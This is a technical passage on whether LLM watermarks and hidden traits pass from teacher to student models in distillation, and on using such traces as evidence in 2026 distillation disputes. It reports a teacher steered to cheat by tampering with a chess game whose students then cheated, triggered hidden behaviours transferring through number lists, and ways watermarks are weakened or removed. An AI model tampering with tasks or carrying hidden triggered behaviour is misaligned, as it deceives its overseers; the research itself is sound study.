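In 2024, the closed-model token test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ for a student whose training data was 10% watermarked. Two years later, essentially the same test failed to detect the watermark in most students whose training data was entirely watermarked. Several differences between the experiments contributed to the weaker result.

In 2024, Sander and colleagues used a green-list watermark with a strong bias (δ = 3) and a two-token window. The 2026 students were instead trained on text with a distortion-free watermark that divides its preferences between two keys, in some cases with a longer window.

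The 2026 students also had less training than the 2024 student, which was fully fine-tuned on about 14 million tokens over 3,000 steps. They were trained with an adapter on 1,900 solutions, probably four to five million tokens, judging by similar solutions in *TextSeal*. Training ran for three epochs in batches of 16, or about 356 steps.

Mathematical solutions also give the watermark fewer choices to influence, because many of their steps are forced. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues show that under the Gumbel-max rule, the score of a watermarked text exceeds chance on average by at least 0.64 times the entropy of the text.

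The type of watermark can't be the whole explanation. When Chang and colleagues switched the 2026 teacher to a green list with k = 2, the token test still flagged only 20% of the students at the 1% threshold. However, their bias of δ = 2 was weaker than the bias used in 2024.

The teacher's style and the length of training probably also matter. With k = 3 and a 0.1% threshold, the token test flagged 64% of the students taught by Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1% of students of the default teacher. The Llama students trained for eight epochs instead of three, and about 92% of the two-word contexts in their answers were repeats. Students of gpt-oss-120B also trained for eight epochs, but only 65% of their two-word contexts were repeats, and the token test flagged 2% of them.

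The watermark reached the students despite the low detection rates. In *TextSeal*, the open-model test gave p-values far below 10⁻³⁰ for a student of nearly the same kind. Chang and colleagues ran three tests on one group of 20 students with k = 3. At the 0.1% threshold, the open-model test on the training solutions flagged all of them, the basin test flagged 85%, and the closed-model token test, which used a million tokens of the students' own writing, flagged none.

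### Later fine-tuning

Developers often train a distilled model further on other data. Sander and colleagues tested whether this removes the watermark's traces from a student whose training data had been 10% watermarked. They fine-tuned the student a second time, on human-written conversations, and repeated the open-model test with new teacher texts. The typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

This loss is smaller than it looks, because it corresponds to a drop from about 7.9 to 5.6 standard deviations. For the same number of scored tokens, the student kept about 70% of its bias. A tester could in principle make up for the loss by scoring twice as many tokens.

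Watermarks that developers teach to a model on purpose provide more evidence. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to produce a green-list watermark with a one-token window. They modified the model in ways common among users of open models and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages in which they detected the watermark at a false-positive rate of 5%.

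| Change to the watermarked model | Passages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Weights stored in 8 or 4 bits | 98–99% |
| Half of the weights set to zero | 98–100% |
| 2,500 steps on mathematics, adapter | 99% |
| 2,500 steps on mathematics, all weights | 55% |
| 2,500 steps on web text, adapter | 52% |
| 2,500 steps on web text, all weights | 22% |

Training on broad web text weakened the watermark most, and most of the loss came early. When all the weights were trained, the rate had fallen to 35% after 500 steps. Training on mathematics weakened the watermark less when the test passages were continuations of news articles, but Gloaguen and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested the model on mathematics. Later training seems to overwrite the preferences that come up in its own text and leave others in place, as the separate-memories account predicts.

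Training on more watermarked text made the watermark last longer. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues compared a model that had learned the watermark from about 40 million tokens with one that had learned it from about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of further training on mathematics, they detected the watermark in 66% of the first model's passages and 91% of the second's. After training on web text, the rates were 73% and 84%. Most distilled students are trained on far fewer watermarked tokens than the second model was. However, like Gu and colleagues, they tested short passages one at a time, which can miss a weak watermark.

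Developers also merge models by combining their weights. When Gloaguen and colleagues merged the watermarked Llama model in equal parts with the unwatermarked original, the detection rate fell to 50%. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) considers merges between descendants of a watermarked model. Merging a fine-tuned version back with the watermarked model preserves more of the watermark than merging two fine-tuned versions, because half of the merged weights still carry the full signal.

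### Compression and reinforcement learning

Chang and colleagues made similar changes to their distilled students. They counted a compressed student as usable if it kept at least 90% of its accuracy on GSM8K. Two methods met this standard: storing the weights in 8 bits, and setting the smallest 10% of them to zero. With k = 3 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the basin test flagged 80% of the students before compression, 85% after the 8-bit conversion, and 77% after the pruning.

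Harsher compression reduced detection, but it also made the students much less accurate. When the researchers set 30% of the weights to zero, the detection rate fell to 7% and accuracy fell from 71% to 29%. So compression alone doesn't seem to let a developer remove the watermark and keep a good model.

The effect of further training depended on its kind. The researchers fine-tuned the students on either 1,900 solutions to programming and science problems or about 1,200 solutions to mathematics problems in eight languages. They also tried reinforcement learning on school mathematics, logic puzzles and following instructions. In this method, the student writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. The table shows the share of students flagged at a 5% false-positive rate. For the last column, the tester fed the student the solutions from its original distillation.

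| Further training | Window | Basin test | Closed-model token test | Open-model token test, training solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and science | k = 1 | 3% | 39% | 92% |
| Programming and science | k = 3 | 6% | 7% | 98% |
| Multilingual mathematics | k = 1 | 33% | 63% | 99% |
| Multilingual mathematics | k = 3 | 21% | 15% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, three tasks | k = 1 | 100% | 57–71% | 100% |
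| Reinforcement learning, three tasks | k = 3 | 100% | 0–10% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning left the basin test's detection rate at 100%, but these runs moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for the supervised training, and changed the students' accuracy on GSM8K by less than three points. Each task also had only 10 to 20 students per window. The result shows that a short run of reinforcement learning doesn't remove the signal, but it is weak evidence about the long runs that developers use to build reasoning models.

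Further supervised training damaged the signal much more. Once the students had been trained on the programming and science solutions, the basin test did no better than chance. The extra training did little harm to the students' math performance. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by one to five points, while accuracy on Math-500, a harder set of problems, fell by one to four.

### Does the basin survive?

*Watermark Basins* nevertheless claims that the basin survives further supervised training and that only the signal in the student's text fades. The main evidence is the last column of the table, where the open-model test still flagged nearly every student.

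That test had an unusual advantage because the tester used the same solutions the student had learned from. A student that remembers a solution will predict many of its tokens, including those the teacher chose because of the key. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the result shows only that the solutions "stay memorised", not that the watermark survives in the weights. When they ran the open-model test on held-out prompts instead, the detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

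Memories of this kind still count as radioactivity, and an owner who has kept the teacher's outputs could use them. But because they are memories of particular texts, they don't show that the student remains in a region that is specific to the key and detectable from new text.

Chang and colleagues also measured how far each later change moved the weights along the watermark axis and found that nearly all the movement was at right angles to it. This is expected for compression, because two unrelated directions in a space with three billion dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1 part in 55,000. The 8-bit conversion moved the weights along the watermark axis by roughly as little as chance would predict.

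In the programming and science training, however, up to 5.3% of the weights' movement was along the watermark axis, thousands of times more than expected for random directions, and it was back towards the clean student. Updates to the same model are not random directions, so some of this overlap may be unrelated to the key. But the researchers' map shows that small steps along this axis can erase the signal, so even a small share of the movement could still weaken it. The training that moved the weights furthest back along the axis also hurt the basin test most.

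The closed-model results for k = 1 are similar. After the programming and science training, the token test still flagged 39% of the students, while the basin test flagged 3%. Some learned token preferences were therefore still detectable in the students' text when the alignment with the key's direction no longer was. The survival claim implies the opposite, that the direction is the more durable part of the trace.

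The basin test is an advance for a tester who sees only a suspect model's text, at least when most of the training data was watermarked and the tester knows what that data was about. Its success shows that texts watermarked with the same key leave a partly shared direction in the students trained on them. But the persistence results are easier to explain if the student holds many separate memories and later training overwrites some of them.

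Developers further train, compress and merge models whether or not they want to remove a watermark. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a developer who targets the inherited watermark directly can remove it while keeping much of the ability the student learned from the teacher.

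## What the watermark shows about other hidden structure

A developer can remove an inherited watermark from a student model, but only after suspecting it is there. A teacher's text may also contain patterns that nobody planted or announced, such as habits of style, preferences and flaws. The watermark is a useful test case for these because researchers know exactly what they put into the text and can measure how much of it the student picked up.

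### The argument in steps

The inference from watermarks to other hidden structure has three premises:

1. Readers can't see the watermark in the teacher's text.
2. The watermark has nothing to do with the task the student is learning.
3. Students trained on the text reproduce the watermark.

If all three are true, a pattern can be invisible and irrelevant to the task and still survive distillation.

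Premise 1 holds for ordinary reading. *Watermark Basins* goes further and treats watermarked answers as indistinguishable from clean text for anyone without the key. This slightly overstates the case for a teacher with a fixed key, because well-chosen prompts can expose its repeated biases, and Gumbel-max teachers sometimes fall into visible loops. But a person reading through a training set, or a program screening it for harmful content, would not find a watermark to remove.

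Premise 2 follows from the key being random, which means the words it favours can't be systematically better for solving an equation or answering a question. Consistent with this, the students' test scores were about the same with and without a watermark.

The experiments in the previous sections support premise 3, and none of the students had access to the key.

The conclusion is only that hidden structure in a teacher model's output can survive in a model trained on it. One clear example is enough to show this, even if the trace is as faint as 25.7% green tokens instead of 25%.

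A student model can learn patterns in its teacher's text that are irrelevant to the task, because training rewards it only for predicting that text. The watermark makes some tokens more likely than others, so learning this bias helps the student predict the next token.

### From "can survive" to "usually survives"

The watermark's persistence doesn't show that most of a teacher's hidden structure survives distillation. The watermark is a single case, and an unrepresentative one because engineers designed it to be detectable. Nobody has a list of a teacher's hidden patterns from which to draw a fair sample.

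Direct evidence also counts against the stronger claim, because a student can inherit only what affects the outputs it imitates. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* tested this with image classifiers that output both category scores and internal features. The researchers put a separate mark in each output of the same teacher, then trained some students to imitate the scores and others to imitate the features. Across ten random seeds, every student carried the mark from the output it had imitated, while detection of the other mark stayed at chance.

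Patterns that do affect the text also vary in how well student models learn them. Students reproduced a watermark with no window almost perfectly, but they hardly reproduced one with a four-token window.

### How unusual is the watermark?

The watermark affects almost every open word choice, while another hidden pattern might appear in one answer in a thousand. A student's success in learning the watermark from 14 million tokens may therefore be weak evidence about rarer patterns. However, the watermark's word preferences after different windows are unrelated, and most windows occur only a few times, so the student sees few examples of each preference. A habit such as ending an answer with a question is a single pattern that appears in every example, and Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, taught students that habit with fewer than 600 examples.

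The watermark depends on short windows of text that recur, and its trace fades as those windows get longer. A pattern that is equally arbitrary and depends on a long or unusual context might therefore disappear altogether. Most natural patterns are more regular, so the fading exaggerates how much of them a student would lose. For example, a teacher that apologises too much after one complaint will probably do so after a differently worded one, and a student can generalise between the two.

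A watermark tester knows the key and may score hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens to find a bias of less than one percentage point. Nobody looking for an unknown pattern would have such a key. Because the watermark test can detect so small a bias, a positive result doesn't show that the surviving structure is large. But the student has the same bias whether or not anyone holds the key, so it may still have inherited a pattern even if a tester without the right key finds nothing.

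The watermark is evidence of a shift in the student's word choice, not of a change in its behaviour. A student that writes "nice" slightly more often than "lovely" still gives the same advice and solves the same problems. Evidence that hidden structure can change what a student does has to come from experiments that measure behaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments in which a teacher model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, generated data unrelated to that trait. A student model trained on the data acquired the trait.

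Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the best-known version of the subliminal learning experiment. They told the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings 100 times each.

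When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best adapter rank. A change that large is noticeable without a key or a million-token sample.

The effect was fragile, however. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the instruction placed at the start of a conversation. With an empty system prompt, the same student's wolf rate was only 12.9%. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt restored most of the effect for the two animals tested. So this trait, like the watermark, showed mainly after tokens that were present in training. The effect also shrank at very high adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which is why Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced the effect with full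 fine-tuning in a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

Subliminal learning differs from radioactivity in what the training text contains. A watermarked training set has a pattern that anyone with the key can measure by counting green tokens, and the student inherits that pattern. The number lists in subliminal learning carry a trace of the teacher's internal state, which the student's network turns back into a preference for wolves, though the lists never mention them.

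This may be why the teacher and student usually have to share a base model, the model from which both started. Tang and colleagues summarise the theory of Cloud and colleagues: under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the student start at the shared weights, and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The component of this step along d is proportional to

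d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. So almost any data on which the two models' outputs differ pulls the student towards the teacher, including lists of numbers. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and nothing guarantees that its step points towards the trait.

In the wolf experiment, only the teacher's instructions differed, not its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction works roughly like a fixed vector added to the network's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector. Traits that such a vector couldn't induce, including fondness for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, did not transfer. Across the traits tested, the correlation between how well a vector induced a trait and how well the trait transferred was 0.752. A vector from one model also improved predictions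 of that model's own text more reliably than predictions of another model's text.

### How much a shared base model matters

Later experiments suggest that a student can pick up a teacher's hidden preference without sharing its base model, though the effect is much stronger when it does. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The student built from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built from a Llama model did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run at this size, but smaller runs showed the same gap.

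Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model that researchers have retrained several times with different starting weights or a different order of training data. For each combination, they counted the students that gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column gives the median rise in probability among the counted students, relative to a matched control.

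| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates were higher than chance would explain. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to weaken the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation may produce different rates.

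A watermark, by contrast, does not depend on the teacher and student having a common origin. In the earlier experiments, it also passed to students from other model families, even to one with a different vocabulary.

In some models, the two phenomena are more alike than this contrast suggests. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased Pythia teacher began its lists with each number. They then took an unbiased model's lists and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. Students trained on these artificial lists still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect. The carrier in this case resembles a watermark with no window, which favors the same tokens in every context. In four OLMo models, however, the artificial lists preserved only 5 to 36% of the effect, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must have mattered more.

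A shared base model also matters less when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the students wrote ordinary text themselves and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. A fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of that signal was hardly hidden, because the probabilities included those for animal names. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed animal names, the transfer dropped sharply, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

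### Skills and conduct

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complex than naming a favourite animal can pass the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, which it did correctly 95.2% of the time, and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They then filtered out anything to do with counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. With a different adapter setting, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%.

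They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess program, where it could win only by tampering with the game, and then had it write number lists. Students trained on the lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which an ordinary customer would not usually see.

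So hidden structure can change behavior as well as word choice, which the watermark experiments could not have shown. But all these students started from the same model as their teacher. When Dubiński and colleagues instead trained a Nemotron model on a Qwen teacher's answers, it scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for its control. The model reached 80.9% when they trained it on the task directly, so it could learn the skill.

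A trait that transfers to a student may not show in everything the student does. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students trained on number lists to interpret the prompts for an image generator. The generator drew a student's favourite animal more often than it did with the original model, but it did not use the student's favourite colour or style more often. Their method for reading a trait from a student's weights identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that a test of behaviour alone would have missed because they never appeared in the pictures.

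### A mark carried by scores

Researchers have also planted marks in things other than word choice. In *Radioactive Feedback*, the student writes several answers to each problem, an evaluating model scores them from 0 to 100, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The student never trains on anything the teacher wrote.

The evaluator's owner registers a secret set of preferences, each between two equally acceptable alternatives. The preferences for the smaller students were about form, such as whether to use double or single quotation marks and whether to start a conclusion with "Therefore" or "So", while those for the largest student were about method, such as top-down or bottom-up programming. If an answer deserves at least 60 points, the evaluator adds 5 when it uses the preferred alternative and subtracts 5 when it uses the other.

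Five points can matter because the training method compares each answer only with others to the same problem. Suppose four answers all deserve 90, and two of them use the preferred quotation marks. Their scores are then 95, 95, 85 and 85. The program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two perfect answers and two worthless ones would give the same numbers. When answers are equally good, the secret preference therefore determines which ones the training reinforces.

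When the scores were marked with one preference, the student's correct answers matched it 6 to 65 percentage points more often than those of a student trained on unmarked scores. With four preferences at once, the increase was 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine pairings of student and evaluator. The marks changed task accuracy by −0.3 to +2.1 points. The marks also appeared in the student's answers to problem sets it had not trained on.

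The researchers tested for this by ranking each suspect against 100 reference models trained without the marked scores. All eight marked students scored above every reference, which gives a p-value of 1/101, the smallest this comparison allows. None of 40 unmarked models from other families crossed the threshold. However, further training could deliberately remove the effect. Penalising the largest student for the registered preferences reduced it to 1.8 points.

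These results show that a carrier can contain as little as one number per answer. The student learned these preferences because the scores consistently rewarded them, so the results don't show that a score passes on everything about the evaluator. By the same logic, an evaluator with an accidental preference for double quotation marks would pass that on too.

### A mark carried by conversation

The watermark in *Asking Back* is a habit in how the teacher responds to its user. Yang and colleagues gave the teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a hidden instruction to end its answers with a question about the user's purpose or situation. The instruction applied to every prompt in one version and to a fixed 19% of prompts in another. A third version used the same 19% but replaced the question with a phrase of advice, such as "In practice, this works best when".

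They trained small base models from three families on about 3,000 answers for each version, with three runs each. This made 63 students, including controls and versions with paraphrased prompts. None of the students received the hidden instruction. Another model then judged whether each student's answers to 561 new prompts contained the marker. The table gives the share of answers judged to contain it.

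| Model | Question, unmarked data | Question in every answer | Question in 19% | Advice in 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 0.2% | 90.9% | 17.9% | about 17% |
| Gemma student | 0.0% | 80.9% | 15.5% | 11.7% |
| OLMo student | 0.7% | 73.6% | 32.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen student | 1.7% | 41.1% | 16.0% | 7.4% |

For advice, the students trained on unmarked data had rates of 1 to 2%, which means that marker also passed to all three families. The habit is far easier to detect than a watermark. Fifty answers from the Qwen student in the 19% version would contain about eight questions. A student trained on unmarked data would have about a 2 in a million chance of producing that many.

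Unlike a watermark, this carrier is visible to users. They can read the questions but can't see that the questions identify the teacher. In a small study, 20 people rated conversations with and without the markers, and the average ratings differed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

These results don't show that the students learned something about conversation rather than particular words. Yang and colleagues argue that they did, because the two markers, a closing question and an embedded piece of advice, have no wording or syntax in common. But different students learned the two markers, and each student could have learned its marker as a familiar phrase in a familiar place.

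The 19% version is more informative because the teacher asked its question only on an arbitrary list of prompts. The Gemma and Qwen students asked about as often as the teacher but had no way to predict on which new prompts the teacher would have asked. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student that can't learn the hidden condition asks at the average rate instead. This doesn't account for the OLMo student, which asked almost twice as often as its teacher, and they don't explain that result.

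### Habits nobody planted

All the marks so far were deliberate, so they might pass on more easily than a teacher's natural quirks. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) looked for those natural quirks. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on the outputs of five open teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher.

A classifier that used only the similarity between a student's text and a teacher's performed about as well as guessing. The teachers also did not reliably assign the highest probability to text by their own students.

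Grammar was more revealing. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house in" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, and collected the most common sequences of four. A simple classifier based on these sequences identified the right teacher in 51 to 71% of cases across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. Classifiers based on sequences of actual words were right in 44 to 68% of cases. The students had evidently learned some of their teachers' grammatical patterns along with the task.

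*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the same effect with a classifier trained to tell two models' answers apart. Its accuracy was 96.5% at first, but fell to 59.8% after both models were fine-tuned on the same machine-written dataset, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When two models were trained on data from different sources, its accuracy was 98.9%. The training data had largely replaced the models' own habits with those of its source.

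These habits also support the modest conclusion, and they are a less artificial example than the watermark because nobody designed them to be detectable. But they are weaker proof of origin. The classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues had to choose among five known teachers, with no option for "none of these". Two teachers trained on similar data may also have similar habits, whereas two companies that draw watermark keys at random will almost never draw the same one.

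### Neither a lower nor an upper bound

The watermark doesn't give a lower bound on how well students inherit hidden structure, because some other patterns pass to them less well. Image classifiers failed to inherit marks in outputs they didn't imitate, a preference for raccoons didn't pass through number lists, and letter counting didn't pass from Qwen to Nemotron. These patterns failed to pass even though the watermark looks like a hard case, since its preferences are arbitrary and a student can't generalise from one to the next.

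The strength of an inherited watermark also doesn't set an upper limit on how much of another pattern a student can pick up. The student trained only on watermarked data showed less than a quarter of its teacher's green-token bias on new text. But the Gemma student asked its closing question 89% as often as its teacher, and the OLMo student in the 19% version asked more often than its teacher did. Watermark strength is therefore a poor guide to how much of another pattern a student has learned. More useful guides are whether the pattern changes the outputs that the student imitates, how often the training data repeats the same lesson, and whether the student can generalise from one example to the next. If the data has no visible connection to the trait, it also matters a great deal whether the teacher and student share a base model.

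To pass from teacher to student, a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger would need more than a watermark does. Common windows turn up in almost any text, but a student encounters a triggered behaviour only if its training data contains the trigger and the response together, and it must then learn the condition as well as the behaviour. If the data contains neither, the only known route is subliminal learning, which works best with a shared base model. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a teacher that answered in French 95.5% of the time when the prompt contained a female name. Students from the same base model, trained on 90,000 of the teacher's number lists and its next-token probabilities, answered in French for 23.5% of the prompts with female names and for none of the others. Without the probabilities, a student needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate peaked at 17.0%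 before falling to 8.5%. A tester would also have to guess the trigger, because a student that answers every other prompt in English shows no sign of the behaviour.

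## Using radioactivity as evidence of unauthorized distillation

### The accusations and the reply

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

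Anthropic's evidence came mostly from its own records of how people used Claude. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax traffic matched the company's public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

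OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025 (ITPro, *What is AI distillation?*). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

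According to the advisory's summary, the companies gained access through cloud providers, resellers that remove information about the user, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

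China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*).

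The newspaper's objection has some merit, because outsiders can't inspect the account records behind these accusations. Anthropic's report is detailed enough to be credible, but readers still have to trust the company about what the records contain. The ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't address any particular campaign.

None of this public evidence comes from an inherited watermark. Anthropic cites none, and the agencies' published indicators concern how accounts behave, not traces in the Chinese models. A company may have run a radioactivity test privately. For Claude, such a test would not have worked, because Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, six months after it described the three campaigns, and a student can't inherit a watermark that its training text did not contain.

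Account records show who requested the teacher's answers, but not what the customer did with them. A radioactivity test would help fill that gap by showing that a model was trained on the teacher's text, although it can't identify who obtained the text. An accuser with both kinds of evidence would have a much stronger case than one with either alone.

### Claude's watermark and the EU marking duty

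Text watermarks became common in 2026 because of a transparency law. According to Anthropic, the EU AI Act has required providers serving the European market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older models. In July, Anthropic and several other large AI developers signed the accompanying Code of Practice, which had around 190 signatories in total. Other developers are adding their own watermarks, each with a different key and possibly a different method.

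Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says it is meant to help people judge whether Claude was involved in writing a text. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region, so a developer in Beijing who reaches Claude through a proxy should also receive watermarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the watermark covers Claude models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although Amazon's rollout won't be complete for some models until November.

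Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the user, the organization or the conversation. Anthropic chose not to embed a hidden message of the kind described earlier, which could have identified the account. The watermark could therefore show that a student model had learned from Claude's text, but not which of 24,000 accounts the text came from.

The watermark, like others, is sparse where only one token is right. Anthropic confirms that code generally contains less of it than other text, though comments leave more freedom in word choice. This complicates detecting distillation, because Anthropic found that the three campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. A student trained only on working programs would have fewer watermarked choices to learn from than one trained on essays.

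Reasoning traces are more promising. In *TextSeal*, student models inherited the SynthID-Text watermark from an open teacher model's math solutions, which were watermarked using a three-token window. Anthropic describes its own window only as "a few words", so outsiders can't tell how closely the result applies to Claude.

Some uses of a teacher would leave little or no watermark in the student. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to guide reinforcement learning. A student trained this way writes its own answers and never imitates Claude's wording. Other distillers asked the teacher for large numbers of new problems for a student to practise on. The problems would be watermarked, but the student would learn from its own attempts to solve them. A negative radioactivity test would therefore not rule out either practice.

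Customers can weaken the watermark by accident. Anthropic warns that output from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p setting. Distillers often adjust these settings to get more varied answers.

### From a p-value to an accusation

An accusation of unauthorized distillation based on a radioactivity test combines four claims:

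1. The suspect's output depends on the teacher's watermark key.
2. It does so because the suspect trained on text that the teacher wrote with that key.
3. The suspect's developer obtained that text from the teacher, directly or through an agent.
4. In doing so, the developer broke a law or an agreement.

A low p-value supports only the first claim. The null hypothesis in *Watermark Basins* is that the suspect's outputs on a chosen subject contain no information about the key. The paper argues that any such information can only have come from training on the teacher's watermarked text.

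That argument holds when the tester has the model's weights and takes the precautions against copying described earlier. A closed service could show the watermark for other reasons. It may search the web before answering and quote a page that Claude wrote, or it may not use its own model and instead pass each question to Claude, as the proxy services do. A proxy's answers would carry the watermark at full strength, and the teacher's ordinary detector would find it within a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose. A distilled student would normally show a much fainter trace. A tester should therefore switch off web search where possible and run the ordinary detector as well.

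Even proof that a developer trained a model on the teacher's text wouldn't show that the developer lacked permission. The developer may be the teacher's owner or a licensed partner. Anthropic points out that AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A watermark test would give the same p-values for these students as for a competitor's.

A p-value also doesn't measure how much the student gained. The agencies claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Help Net Security reports that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. Radioactivity couldn't support either point, because a student can show a very small p-value when the tester scores a million tokens, even if the teacher's answers contributed little to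 its abilities.

### How an innocent model picks up the watermark

The hardest step is showing that a developer who trained on the teacher's text took it directly from the teacher. People publish, translate and reuse watermarked text, and other developers may collect it without knowing where it came from.

The largest source is the open web. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release that a person drafted. Anthropic says that corrections to grammar and punctuation may leave too little of the watermark to detect, while a translation carries it throughout because Claude chooses every word. A developer who gathers web pages for training will collect such texts along with everything else.

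A rough calculation shows how this problem could grow. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the tokens in the teacher's text were green, compared with 25% by chance. Suppose 1% of a developer's training text carries one company's watermark at that strength, and the student learns the exact mix. Then 25.23% of its tokens will be green, and a test would need about 570,000 tokens to reach z = 4. That is close to the 600,000 tokens that Sander and colleagues scored for a closed model. The number needed falls with the square of the share:

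| Share of training text with one company's watermark | Green tokens in the student | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.02% | about 57 million |
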